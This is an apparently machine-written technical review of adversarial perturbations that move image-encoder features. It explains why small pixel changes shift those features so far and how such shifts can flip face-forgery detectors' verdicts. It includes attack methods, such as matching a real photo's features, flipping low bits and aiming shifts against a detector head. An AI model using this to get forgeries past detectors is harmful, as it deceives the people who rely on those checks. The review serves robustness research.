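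For matching, suppose the target is a picture that looks quite different, (200, 60, 50, 166). Its features are (132, 24), so the gap is r = (12, 4) and Jᵀr = (40, 32, −32, −40). This time, the pixels change in proportion to Jᵀr, with a step size of 1/40. The first step gives δ = (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1), which shifts the features by (10.8, 0.4) and leaves a gap of (1.2, 3.6).

The first step closes 90% of the gap in the first feature but only 10% in the second, because progress along each singular direction depends on the square of its singular value. Closing 90% of the gap in the second feature takes 22 steps. The search eventually converges to δ = (2, 0, 0, −2). The perturbed image, (122, 110, 100, 88), has exactly the same features as (200, 60, 50, 166), although no pixel has changed by more than 2.

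With a budget of 1 gray level, an exact match is impossible. The first step already produces the best perturbation, which leaves 30% of the original distance.

### Matching unrelated pictures

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) ran the first systematic matching experiments in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They paired a source image with an unrelated "guide" image and searched for a perturbation of the source, usually of at most 10 gray levels, that would reproduce the guide's features. Most tests used layer FC7 of Caffenet, an early convolutional network. This layer's 4,096 features feed the final class scores.

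Although the search used no labels, the network gave the perturbed picture the guide's class in 95 of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's class. Five other networks gave the guide's class in 97% to 100% of pairs. On average, the distance between the perturbed picture's features and the guide's was 12% of the original distance between the source's and the guide's. In a set of more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the perturbed pictures remained closer to their source in feature space than two pictures of the source's class typically are to each other.

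Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the new features looked abnormal. For 71% of pairs, the perturbed image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images' features. In two statistical tests, the perturbed images' features also fell among those of ordinary images near the guide. Perturbations computed from labels failed the same tests, so matching features seems to produce a different kind of error from changing the label.

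Another test shows why the search has to recompute the Jacobian. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source picture and searched for the best perturbation under that approximation. The resulting pictures all stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. The leading singular direction is therefore useful for the first small step but can be a poor approximation of the whole perturbation. The effect doesn't depend on training. At the same budget and layer, the search also left 12% of the distance on a Caffenet with random orthogonal weights.

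Salman and colleagues applied matching to modern encoders, mainly the image encoder of ImageBind, a model that gives pictures, text, sound and other inputs comparable features. The encoder is a CLIP vision transformer with 630 million parameters. They used plain gradient descent to minimize half the squared distance between the picture's features and the target's. The descent converged in about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. They report matches on every picture they tried, from three photograph collections, and similar results on five other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. They also matched targets starting from random noise.

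Unlike Sabour and colleagues, they set no explicit limit on pixel changes. They report that the average change was very small, and they had to multiply the differences by 50 to make them visible in print. But the largest change could be much bigger than the average, so the two experiments can't show whether newer encoders need smaller perturbations. The experiments also differ on linearity. In ImageBind, feature similarity changed roughly linearly as the image moved in a straight line from the original to its perturbed version. Linear approximations work better over shorter distances, which may explain the difference, but the networks also differ.

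### What survives when only the label changes

A perturbation can change the label while the features still represent the original picture. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) tested this in *FDA* with feature inversion, which searches for a picture whose features match a given set. When they inverted the features of a picture perturbed by a standard label attack, the result was very similar to the one they got from the clean picture's features.

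They then designed an attack to destroy this information. At every layer, it weakens the values that are above average in the clean picture and strengthens those that are below. The above-average values only roughly represent the evidence behind the network's current answer, but they worked well enough. The attack's objective doesn't measure distance from the original features, so its gradient is generally not zero at the clean picture.

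The test used a budget of 8 gray levels and ten steps, and its results are averages over 1,000 pictures. On ResNet-152, a convolutional network, the cosine distance between clean and perturbed features just before the class scores was 0.81 for the feature-shifting perturbation, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three label attacks.

Ganeshan and colleagues tested the attacks in practice on a captioning program whose makers had started from a public network, Inception-V3, and trained it further. They computed the perturbations on the public network alone, then scored the program's captions by their agreement with human-written ones. Captions for clean pictures scored 103.2. After label attacks, captions still scored 47 to 49, so they retained a good deal of correct information. After the feature attack, they scored 4.9, only slightly above the 2.8 for pictures of pure noise.

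Feature distance did not predict this result well. On Inception-V3, the cosine distance was 0.55 for the feature attack and 0.51 for one of the label attacks, yet their caption scores differed tenfold. Evidently, last-layer shifts of similar size can leave very different amounts of information for other programs to use.

### Attacks on encoders since 2025

Recent work confirms that features in today's public encoders are easy to shift. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked eight versions of DINOv2, from the family of encoders that several current forgery detectors use. They took 30 steps within a budget of 8 gray levels and required a PSNR of at least 40 dB, which limits the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 gray levels. They also rounded the results to produce valid image files. The cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features fell to between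 0.01 and 0.12, so the features kept almost none of their original direction.

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the CLIP encoder inside models that caption images. Changes of at most 4 gray levels lowered the average caption score of three models by 94.5%. Ten steps were enough to lower it by 84.4%.

Matching a target picture is harder than moving away from the original when the search is short. Zini and colleagues compared the two goals on four models, with 50 steps and a budget of about 13 gray levels. A separate language model judged the models' descriptions of the perturbed images. Moving away made the description differ from the original in at least 93% of cases for every model. Matching made it fit a randomly chosen target picture in 41%, 26%, 9% and 2% of cases for the four models.

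These rates look low beside the near-universal success of Sabour and Salman and their colleagues. Quadrupling the budget helped one model considerably but barely changed the other three, so it probably wasn't the main limit. Too few steps may be part of the reason, since Salman and colleagues used at least 60 times as many, and the four-pixel example shows how slowly a gap can close along a weak singular direction. Zini and colleagues also used a different test, counting a success only if the whole model went on to describe the target.

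A closer feature match isn't always more effective either. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) steered pictures towards the features of a short text, such as "A photo of a" followed by an object's name. They allowed changes of up to 32 gray levels, which viewers would probably notice. A classifier that compares features directly then gave nearly every perturbed picture the chosen label. But captions mentioned something close to the chosen object in only 44% of cases, and pushing the features closer to the target sometimes lowered that figure.

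Such encoders place pictures and texts in separate regions of the feature space, and perturbing a picture to match a text's features can move its features out of the picture region. When Sawai and Zhou added a term that kept the features in the picture region, the rate rose to 57%. Programs that generate text from features presumably work poorly on features unlike those in their training data.

### Why the choice of layer matters

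The formulas leave open which of the encoder's many layers φ refers to. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that Sabour and colleagues' method requires a choice of layer as well as a target picture, whereas many label attacks require only a target label. The choice affects how close a match is possible. For Caffenet, the share of the original distance that remained was much larger in Conv2, an early layer, than in FC7:

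| Budget (gray levels) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 79% | 66% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| FC7 | 32% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 5% |

Conv2 outputs 186,624 numbers, more than the 154,587 in the picture, so it can keep nearly all the detail that distinguishes two pictures. FC7 outputs only 4,096. Size is only part of the explanation, because Sabour and colleagues got closer matches in a later layer with 64,896 numbers than in an earlier one with 43,264. When they reconstructed pictures from the features of a perturbed image, those from early layers still resembled the source, while those from late layers resembled the guide.

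Distances in different layers are also hard to compare. Khrulkov and Oseledets used singular directions to compute patterns that each change a network's answer on many pictures. In the convolutional network VGG-19, a pattern from an early layer, with a singular value of 785, changed the answer on 60% of 50,000 pictures. A pattern from a later layer, with a singular value of 3,064, changed it on 52%. The later layer's features moved about four times as far per unit of perturbation, but the network's answer changed slightly less often.

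An attack on a vision transformer can also target the summary vector, the features of the individual patches, or both. Mei and colleagues found that targeting the summary vector cut one model's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, targeting the patch features cut it to 7.1, and targeting both cut it to 10.5. The caption models they attacked use the patch features, so disturbing the summary vector affects them only indirectly. The ranking may not hold for a detector such as GenD, whose head receives only the summary vector.

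The measure of distance mattered even more in Mei and colleagues' tests. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance, the score fell only to 39.6. They suggest that a Euclidean objective can concentrate the shift in a few features that the next part of the model hardly uses.

Fine-tuning can also make a layer harder to match. After Caffenet was fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, Sabour and colleagues could still match its class scores easily, but in FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide. They suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose features. Forgery detectors are also specialised networks, so a search that gets close to the guide in a general encoder may not get as close in a heavily fine-tuned detector. Lightly tuned detectors like GenD are less likely to differ much from the public encoder.

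## Why small pixel changes move features so far

Gradient search finds feature-shifting perturbations easily because encoders are far more sensitive to some patterns of pixel change than to others. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Tiny changes may add up over many pixels, the total may grow with image size, each layer may amplify the differences it receives, and training may reward the use of fragile patterns. More than one can be true, but measurements on real encoders support some of their premises better than others.

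### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a single linear feature, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes it by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. Each term then adds ε|wᵢ|, so the feature rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights.

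With random signs, the terms largely cancel, and the typical change is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all the weights have the same magnitude m, this equals εm√n, and the aligned change is √n times as large. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels, √n is about 388. A random pattern would typically have to change every value by 388 gray levels to move the feature as far as an aligned change of one gray level, which is impossible on a scale of 255 steps.

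Unequal weights reduce this advantage. The factor is about 310 if the weights follow a normal distribution, and there is no advantage if a single pixel value has all the weight. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm instead, the factor is √n for any weights, because the perturbation can put most of its change where the weights are large.

The argument also holds for models much simpler than a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the full range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

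Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how much a perturbation's pattern matters. They computed perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 6% of the pixel range that made a linear digit classifier mislabel every image. Random noise about 17 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly.

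Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small pixel changes to have large effects. The most common building block of these networks, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two behaviours, the network is exactly linear. In a network trained on digits, the class scores changed almost linearly with the size of a gradient-based perturbation, and the wrong answers covered a continuous range of sizes. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that inputs causing such errors form rare pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, much as rational numbers lie among the reals.

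*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity premise directly. A ReLU network divides the space of pictures into regions and applies one linear formula in each, so the test located every region boundary along a straight line. The line from a picture to its perturbed version crossed significantly more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which goes too far. The formula may hardly change at a boundary, so the number of boundaries doesn't show how much the Jacobian changes. The accumulation argument also doesn't need exact linearity, only many small contributions that add up in the same direction.

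### Why larger pictures are more exposed

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, n, although the expression εmn suggests that it grows in proportion to n. Engineers usually start training from random weights with a variance of 1/n, which keeps a feature in the same range however many inputs it has. The typical weight then has a magnitude of 1/√n, so the aligned change is ε × n/√n = ε√n. Going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies the number of values by 49 and the sensitivity by 7.

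For example, suppose the weights are +1/388 or −1/388 at random and each pixel value has a standard deviation of 60 gray levels across a set of pictures. The feature then typically also has a standard deviation of about 60. An aligned change of one gray level per pixel moves the feature by 388, more than six times its usual variation, while a random change of the same size moves it by about 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds for almost all standard feed-forward networks before training, nearly regardless of architecture. The proof concerns the gradient of the training loss. To first order, a perturbation of budget ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the magnitudes of that gradient's entries. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training and faded only when they strongly penalised large gradients. They also found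 that training longer than the training loss required could slightly improve test accuracy but greatly increased the gradients.

These results indicate that the cause lies in the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should make images easier to classify, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. They reject other researchers' earlier argument that robust classification is inherently harder in high dimensions, which relies on the data spreading out over those dimensions, because images don't spread out this way.

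### Amplification from layer to layer

An encoder's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

holds for every picture x and every perturbation δ. It limits how far the features can move per unit of pixel change. At a single picture, the corresponding local constant is σ₁, the largest singular value of the Jacobian.

Szegedy and colleagues used this constant to explain how depth could make a network unstable. If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of L₁, and the next by at most L₂, together they can stretch it by at most L₁L₂. A ReLU never increases a distance, so a layer's constant is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For the eight layers of AlexNet, they calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to a bound of about 790,000 for all eight layers together.

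Such a product is only an upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound doesn't prove that large shifts occur, although a small one rules them out. The layers may not all amplify the same differences most. Suppose one layer multiplies horizontal differences by 10 and vertical ones by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their constants is 100, but together they leave every difference unchanged.

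Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the product with direct measurements on a version of AlexNet, using the features from its last convolutional layer:

| Measure | Feature change per unit of pixel change |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' bounds | 2,510 |
| Largest local constant at 500 photographs | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio for a million random pairs of photographs | 0.0073 |

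The product is about 1,700 times the largest local constant, so multiplying the layers' worst cases exaggerates the sensitivity. According to Zou and colleagues, this happens because the pattern that a layer amplifies most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce, and because ReLUs and pooling tend to shrink distances. The overestimate grows with depth. For GoogLeNet, which has many more layers, the product was almost 10¹³, while the largest ratio for pairs of photographs was 0.048.

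The local constant is about 200 times the largest ratio of feature change to pixel change between photographs. Close to a given photograph, AlexNet is far more sensitive to changes along its leading singular direction than to the differences between ordinary pictures. Zou and colleagues think this is because the leading direction varies from one photograph to another and the high sensitivity extends only a very short distance. When they moved a photograph along its leading direction, the ratio fell as the perturbation grew.

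*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

The product has a further problem for vision transformers such as CLIP's image encoder, because self-attention, the step that passes information between patches, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Normalisation layers keep its inputs within a fixed range, however, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that within such a range the constant is at most a fixed multiple of √N, where N is the number of vectors self-attention processes. In two language models, they found that the local constant grew like the fourth root of N on ordinary text and like √N on inputs they designed to be difficult. For the 257 vectors in GenD's encoder (256 patches and a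 summary), the square root is about 16 and the fourth root about 4. These figures show how the constant grows with the number of patches, but its actual size also depends on the learned weights and may be quite different.

### Fragile patterns that training rewards

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the sensitivity to the training data. They argue that pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns. The paper calls them "features", meaning properties of the data rather than an encoder's output vector.

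For two classes, let y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern is present in a picture x. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the average is still at least some number γ ≥ 0 when each picture is given the perturbation δ within the budget that makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a later reply, restates the definition of a useful but non-robust pattern as one that is useful but not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

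Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training pictures so that a network assigned each one to a chosen class, then labelled each picture with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but new networks trained only on these pictures classified unperturbed test pictures well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary pictures.

In the opposite test, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were less vulnerable but also less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in fine detail spread over a whole picture.

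The experiments show that fragile patterns can be useful, but not that they cause all the sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that a network with random weights is vulnerable even though it has learned no patterns. Sabour and colleagues matched features on an untrained Caffenet as closely as on the trained one. Learned patterns may still determine which pixel changes matter in a trained network. This seems particularly plausible for forgery detectors, since they are trained to find faint traces that people overlook.

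### How strongly real encoders respond

In ImageBind's encoder, the directions that Salman and colleagues optimised moved the features about 100 times faster than random directions and about 10,000 times faster than directions in the Jacobian's null space. The null space consists of the pixel patterns that, according to the Jacobian, should have no effect. They also found that the rate of change along each singular direction agreed well with its singular value, and concluded that the linear model is a good local approximation.

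Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested seven public encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three had learned from labelled photographs; two, including DINOv2, from unlabelled photographs; and two, including CLIP, from captions. The Jacobian predicts that a perturbation along its leading singular direction will shift the features about 130 to 220 times as far as one of the same Euclidean norm in a random direction.

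Both results fit the accumulation argument. With many features, the predicted advantage of the leading direction is σ₁√n/√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). This would be √n, or 388, if a single pixel pattern produced all the movement, and only 12 if 1,024 patterns were equally effective. An advantage of 130 to 220 corresponds to about three to nine equally strong patterns, so a few patterns account for most of the predicted response.

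### Where the linear prediction breaks down

A perturbation has to be large enough to matter in practice, so we need to know up to what size the Jacobian's prediction holds. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the actual feature shift with the predicted shift, Jδ, for perturbations with root-mean-square sizes from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels. Their "departure scale" is the smallest size at which the squared length of the shift differs from its predicted value by more than about 10%, or the cosine similarity between the two shifts falls below 0.9.

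Along random directions, the median departure scale ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding a picture to whole gray levels introduces an error of about 0.29, so in six of the seven encoders the prediction typically failed at a change smaller than the rounding error. Along the leading singular direction, it failed at even smaller changes, and in four encoders, including CLIP, the median was at or below the smallest size tested.

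The effect of larger perturbations depended on their direction. Along random directions, the features first moved farther than predicted. The squared shift peaked at 1.3 to 8 times the prediction, for perturbations of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, and fell below the prediction somewhere between 4 and 20 gray levels. Along the leading singular direction, the median shift never exceeded the prediction. At 1.17 gray levels, the tested size closest to one gray level, the squared shift was at most 3.2% of the prediction, so the length of the shift was at most 18% of the predicted length (√0.032 ≈ 0.18).

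CLIP had the largest shortfall. Along its leading direction, the squared shift had dropped to half the prediction by 0.017 gray levels. At 1.17 gray levels, it was only 0.06% of the prediction, so the shift had 2.4% of the predicted length. If the predicted shift at 0.017 gray levels has a length of 1, the figures are:

| Perturbation along CLIP's leading direction | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
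|---|---|---|
| 0.017 gray levels | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.17 gray levels | 69 | 1.7 |

Making the perturbation 69 times larger made the feature shift only about 2.4 times longer. The shift also changed direction. When the perturbation reached 0.18 gray levels, the median cosine similarity between the actual and predicted shifts had fallen to 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

The leading direction also loses most of its advantage over a random one. The Jacobian predicts a shift 130 to 220 times as long along the leading direction as along a random one. At 1.17 gray levels, CLIP's actual shift along the leading direction is only 2.4% of the predicted length, which is three to five times the shift predicted for a random direction. But CLIP's actual shifts along random directions can be up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as predicted, so the leading direction really moves the features about one to five times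 as far as a random one. This estimate is rough because it combines separate medians and uses the range for all seven encoders. The same calculation for DINOv2 gives about 8 to 40 times as far.

The Jacobian's null space changes too. In most pictures, once perturbations that the Jacobian predicts will have no effect reached around one gray level, they moved the features of trained encoders about as much as it predicts for a random direction. Salman and colleagues' factor of 10,000 therefore probably applies only to very small changes. Their conclusion that the linear model works locally is compatible with these measurements if "locally" means well below one gray level.

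### Why the search has to recompute the gradient

These measurements explain why following one direction up to the budget works badly. Most of the gain comes in the first small fraction of a gray level. After a small step, the Jacobian and the most effective directions are different, so a search that recomputes the gradient can keep finding efficient changes. That would explain how Pulfer and colleagues turned DINOv2's features by almost 90 degrees in only 30 steps.

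Szymkowiak and colleagues also tracked how features move as a perturbation grows steadily in a random direction. In the four encoders they examined this way, the features kept moving faster than at the start, but they also kept changing direction. From about 0.3 gray levels in three encoders and 0.6 in DINOv2, the cosine similarity between the features' current and starting directions of movement was typically below 0.5. Beyond 1.0 to 2.7 gray levels, it was below 0.1. Because of this turning, the features traveled a long way but ended up closer to their starting point than predicted.

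DeepFool, an older attack, replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, steps just past the nearest boundary between two classes, and repeats until the label changes. If the approximation were accurate, one step would always be enough. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' tests on four classifiers, the first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of pictures. The median number of steps was one when the first step was no longer than the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times as long.

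The gradient remains useful even where it is inaccurate. ODIN, a method for recognising unusual inputs, adjusts every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels in the direction that should raise the classifier's confidence. The confidence score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of pictures, but the median change was 31% to 64% of the predicted size. A search can work despite such errors because it uses the gradient mainly to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, and it can correct the size of the change at the next step.

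The results support Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that small pixel changes add up when they follow the gradient, and the advantage over random changes is about as large as expected from their argument. The results weaken the part of their explanation that relies on linearity, because encoders aren't approximately linear over a whole gray level, let alone eight. A straight-line calculation overestimates the effect of the leading direction at least fivefold at that size.

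Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated the others in their experiments, which used a budget of about 1.3 gray levels. There is also some tension between this and the results of Szymkowiak and colleagues, who measured departure scales well below that budget. But the two teams measured different quantities. The average increase in the loss can track gradient size across networks even if the Jacobian poorly predicts how far a particular picture's features will move.

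### How the response forms during training

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether the short range of the linear prediction comes from a network's design or from training. In untrained networks, the median departure scale along random directions was 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 (a small vision transformer) and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T (a recent convolutional network), so the largest was about 50 times the smallest. In trained versions, the scales were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.12, which differ by a factor of 1.3.

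They also followed one ConvNeXt-T through 128 passes over the ImageNet training set. During the first third of the first pass, the median departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels, and the features tended to move less than predicted. About two-thirds through that pass, the features of 93% of pictures moved farther than predicted at some perturbation size, up from 16%. The departure scale fell to 1.4 gray levels by the end of the first pass and to 0.17 by the end of training.

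A similar experiment compared networks of 8 to 218 layers. Before training, the departure scale, which measures how soon the linear prediction fails, fell in inverse proportion to depth. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth, so depth alone can't explain how trained networks respond. Deeper networks could still amplify perturbations more, though, because the departure scale doesn't measure how sensitive the features are.

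Training labels also affect how far features move. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on small photographs, some with correct labels and some with the same labels randomly shuffled. The networks with shuffled labels memorised all of them but did not generalise, scoring 10.5% on a ten-class test. With correct labels, the features moved farther than predicted along random directions for 85% of test pictures, or 92% with a smoother alternative to the ReLU. With shuffled labels, this happened for none of the test pictures, and the departure scale was 2.5 to 3.2 times as large.

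The stronger-than-predicted response thus seems to depend on learning patterns that connect pictures with their labels, which gives Ilyas and colleagues' explanation some support. The support is indirect because the experiment used random directions, not perturbations designed to cause errors, and didn't test whether the patterns were fragile. However, the effect persisted when Szymkowiak and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained encoders on 1,000 pictures with shuffled labels. Those encoders may have kept the patterns they had learned earlier, since they needed only 8 to 17 passes to memorise the new labels.

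### What this means for forgery detectors

None of these studies measured a forgery detector. The closest evidence comes from the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders, which belong to the same families as the encoders in many current detectors. GenD's encoder is nearly unchanged from the public version, so its sensitivity is probably similar. But Szymkowiak and colleagues tested a smaller version of CLIP than GenD uses, and they measured its features without rescaling them. GenD rescales its features to length 1, which removes any part of a shift that only changes the feature vector's length.

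Detectors also receive aligned crops of faces, while most of the measurements used general photographs. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested three of the encoders on 256 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion and found median departure scales of 0.10 to 0.20 gray levels along random directions, about the same as for photographs. In all seven encoders, the less fine texture a picture had, the sooner the prediction tended to fail. The prediction might therefore have a shorter range on faces, because skin is smooth, although the correlation was only moderate.

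Repeating the measurement on a detector would take fairly little compute. For each encoder, computing the Jacobians and singular directions for 1,000 pictures took at most 1.7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the full set of tests took 9 to 18 hours. The same tests could measure GenD's sensitivity before and after fine-tuning, on both real and forged faces.

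## From a shifted feature to a wrong verdict

The argument that sensitive encoders make forgery detectors unreliable has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A change to the pixels that nobody would notice can move a picture's features a long way.
2. The detector's verdict depends only on the features.
3. So a change that nobody would notice can reverse the verdict.

There is good evidence that small image perturbations can cause large feature shifts in public encoders. Pulfer and colleagues, for example, turned DINOv2's features by almost 90 degrees with a root-mean-square change of at most about 2.6 gray levels. A detector's head receives only the encoder's features, so its verdict depends entirely on them. But a large shift doesn't necessarily change the verdict, because features can move a long way without crossing the boundary between "fake" and "real".

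### The part of the shift that counts

With the simplest head, s = w · z + b, a feature shift Δz changes the score by

Δs = w · Δz = ‖w‖ ‖Δz‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weights. Suppose a forgery's score exceeds the threshold by a margin m. It passes as real once the shift's component against the weights is longer than m/‖w‖. Movement at right angles to the weights has no effect on the score. GenD's head computes two scores, but the formula still applies if w is the difference between the two weight vectors.

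Take features of length 1, as in GenD, a weight vector of length 10 and a threshold at a score of 0. A forgery with a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of being fake, has a margin of 3. To pass as real, it needs a shift with a component of just over 3/10 = 0.3 against the weights. If two feature vectors of length 1 are a distance d apart, their cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2, which gives the following results:

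| Direction of the shift | Length | Cosine similarity to the original | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the weights | 0.8 | 0.68 | 3 | fake |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.68 | about 2.75 to 3.25 | fake |
| Against the weights | 0.3 | 0.955 | 0 | fake, only just |
| Against the weights | 0.31 | 0.952 | −0.1 | real |
| Against the weights | 0.6 | 0.82 | −3 | real |

The exact minimum depends slightly on b, because the features have to stay on the sphere. With b = 0, it is 0.304.

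A large shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong verdict. The shift of 0.31 reverses the verdict even though the original and shifted features have a cosine similarity close to 1. The shift of 0.8 at right angles to the weights leaves the score unchanged, and even features turned by 90 degrees can keep the same score.

A feature shift in a random direction changes the score almost as little as one at right angles to the direction that the score depends on. In a space of 1,024 features, a random shift typically has only 1/32 of its length along any given direction, so a shift of 0.8 changes the score by about 0.25. A random shift would typically need a length of 9.6 to use up the margin, but no two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart.

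The detector's confidence doesn't show how large a feature shift its verdict can withstand. Doubling w and b raises the forgery's score from 3 to 6 and the predicted probability that it is fake from 95% to 99.8%. But the weight vector also doubles in length, so a shift of just over 0.3 can still reverse the verdict.

### Aiming the shift

An attacker with the whole detector can aim at the head's direction from the start. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is Jᵀw, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The encoder's greatest sensitivity, σ₁, only sets an upper limit on the length of that gradient:

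‖Jᵀw‖₂ ≤ σ₁‖w‖₂

The two sides are equal only if the weights are parallel to the feature shift caused by perturbing the image along the leading singular direction. An encoder can therefore be extremely sensitive to perturbations that don't change its head's output.

An attacker who doesn't know the head can instead try to match the features of a real photograph. If a forgery has exactly the same features as a photograph the detector accepts, then by the second premise the detector accepts the forgery too. This version of the argument is valid for any head, but it requires a much stronger first premise, that a small change can give a fake face the features of a real one. Salman and colleagues achieved such matches on general photographs without limiting the pixel changes. Nobody has shown the same for a tuned face-forgery detector under a tight limit.

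Merely moving features away from where they started is less reliable, because different heads on one encoder can use very different directions. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, trained linear heads on frozen CLIP features. Heads trained on the same pictures from different random starts had directions with a similarity of 0.989, where 1 means identical. The similarity was −0.207 between a head trained mainly on GAN images and one trained on images from recent diffusion generators. A shift that moves the score of one of these two heads toward "real" may leave the other's score unchanged or even move it slightly toward "fake".

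*Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) shows an aimed shift. In two-dimensional maps of CLIP's features, perturbed fake pictures of dogs and cats moved towards the real photographs instead of scattering. Perturbed real photographs also moved, but detection accuracy on them stayed at 100%, so their shift changed no verdicts. The maps are only a rough guide, because the method used to draw them preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between points.

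Some detectors have more complicated heads than a weighted sum, but a weighted sum still seems to approximate them well. In *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a weighted sum of the features reproduced nearly all the variation in the scores of two face-forgery detectors (R² of 0.998 and 0.987). The fit used ordinary videos, so the approximation may be worse for perturbed ones.

### What attacks with full access achieve

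White-box attacks test the missing step directly, since they succeed only if a small pixel change takes the score past the threshold.

In the best-known result, from 2020, Carlini and Farid cut a ResNet-50 detector's AUC from about 0.95 to 0.0005 by flipping the lowest bit of pixel values, which changes each value by one gray level. Flipping bits in 1% of the pixels let half of the fakes pass as real, 4% let 89.7% pass, and less than 11% was enough for nearly all of them.

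Even smaller changes were enough when pixel values were not rounded to whole gray levels. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.02 reduced the share of fakes caught to 50%, and one of 0.1 reduced it to 0.1%. These are root-mean-square changes of about 0.013 and 0.07 gray levels. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file erased them, so Carlini and Farid switched to flipping bits. When they flipped bits in half of the pixels, a second detector, designed to recognise frequency patterns that GANs leave, went from catching 99% of ProGAN's images to catching none.

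In another test, they altered a generator latent instead of the finished pixels, which lowered the first detector's AUC on StyleGAN faces from 0.99 to 0.17. The resulting faces look very similar to the originals but aren't the same pictures, so this test is weaker evidence about invisible changes.

Both detectors were convolutional networks trained end to end, a design few leading detectors use now. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP-based detectors are more resistant to attack. They attacked four convolutional detectors and four CLIP-based ones, using 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from latent diffusion models. Two of the CLIP-based detectors had a frozen encoder with a linear head, and the other two were fully fine-tuned.

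Three attacks that tailored the perturbation to each picture succeeded 100% of the time on all eight detectors, even at the lower of two strengths, where the average PSNR was above 36 dB (a root-mean-square change of about 4 gray levels). A fourth attack, which added the same pattern to every picture, succeeded more than 70% of the time. CLIP's better performance on unfamiliar generators therefore gave no protection against an attacker with full access.

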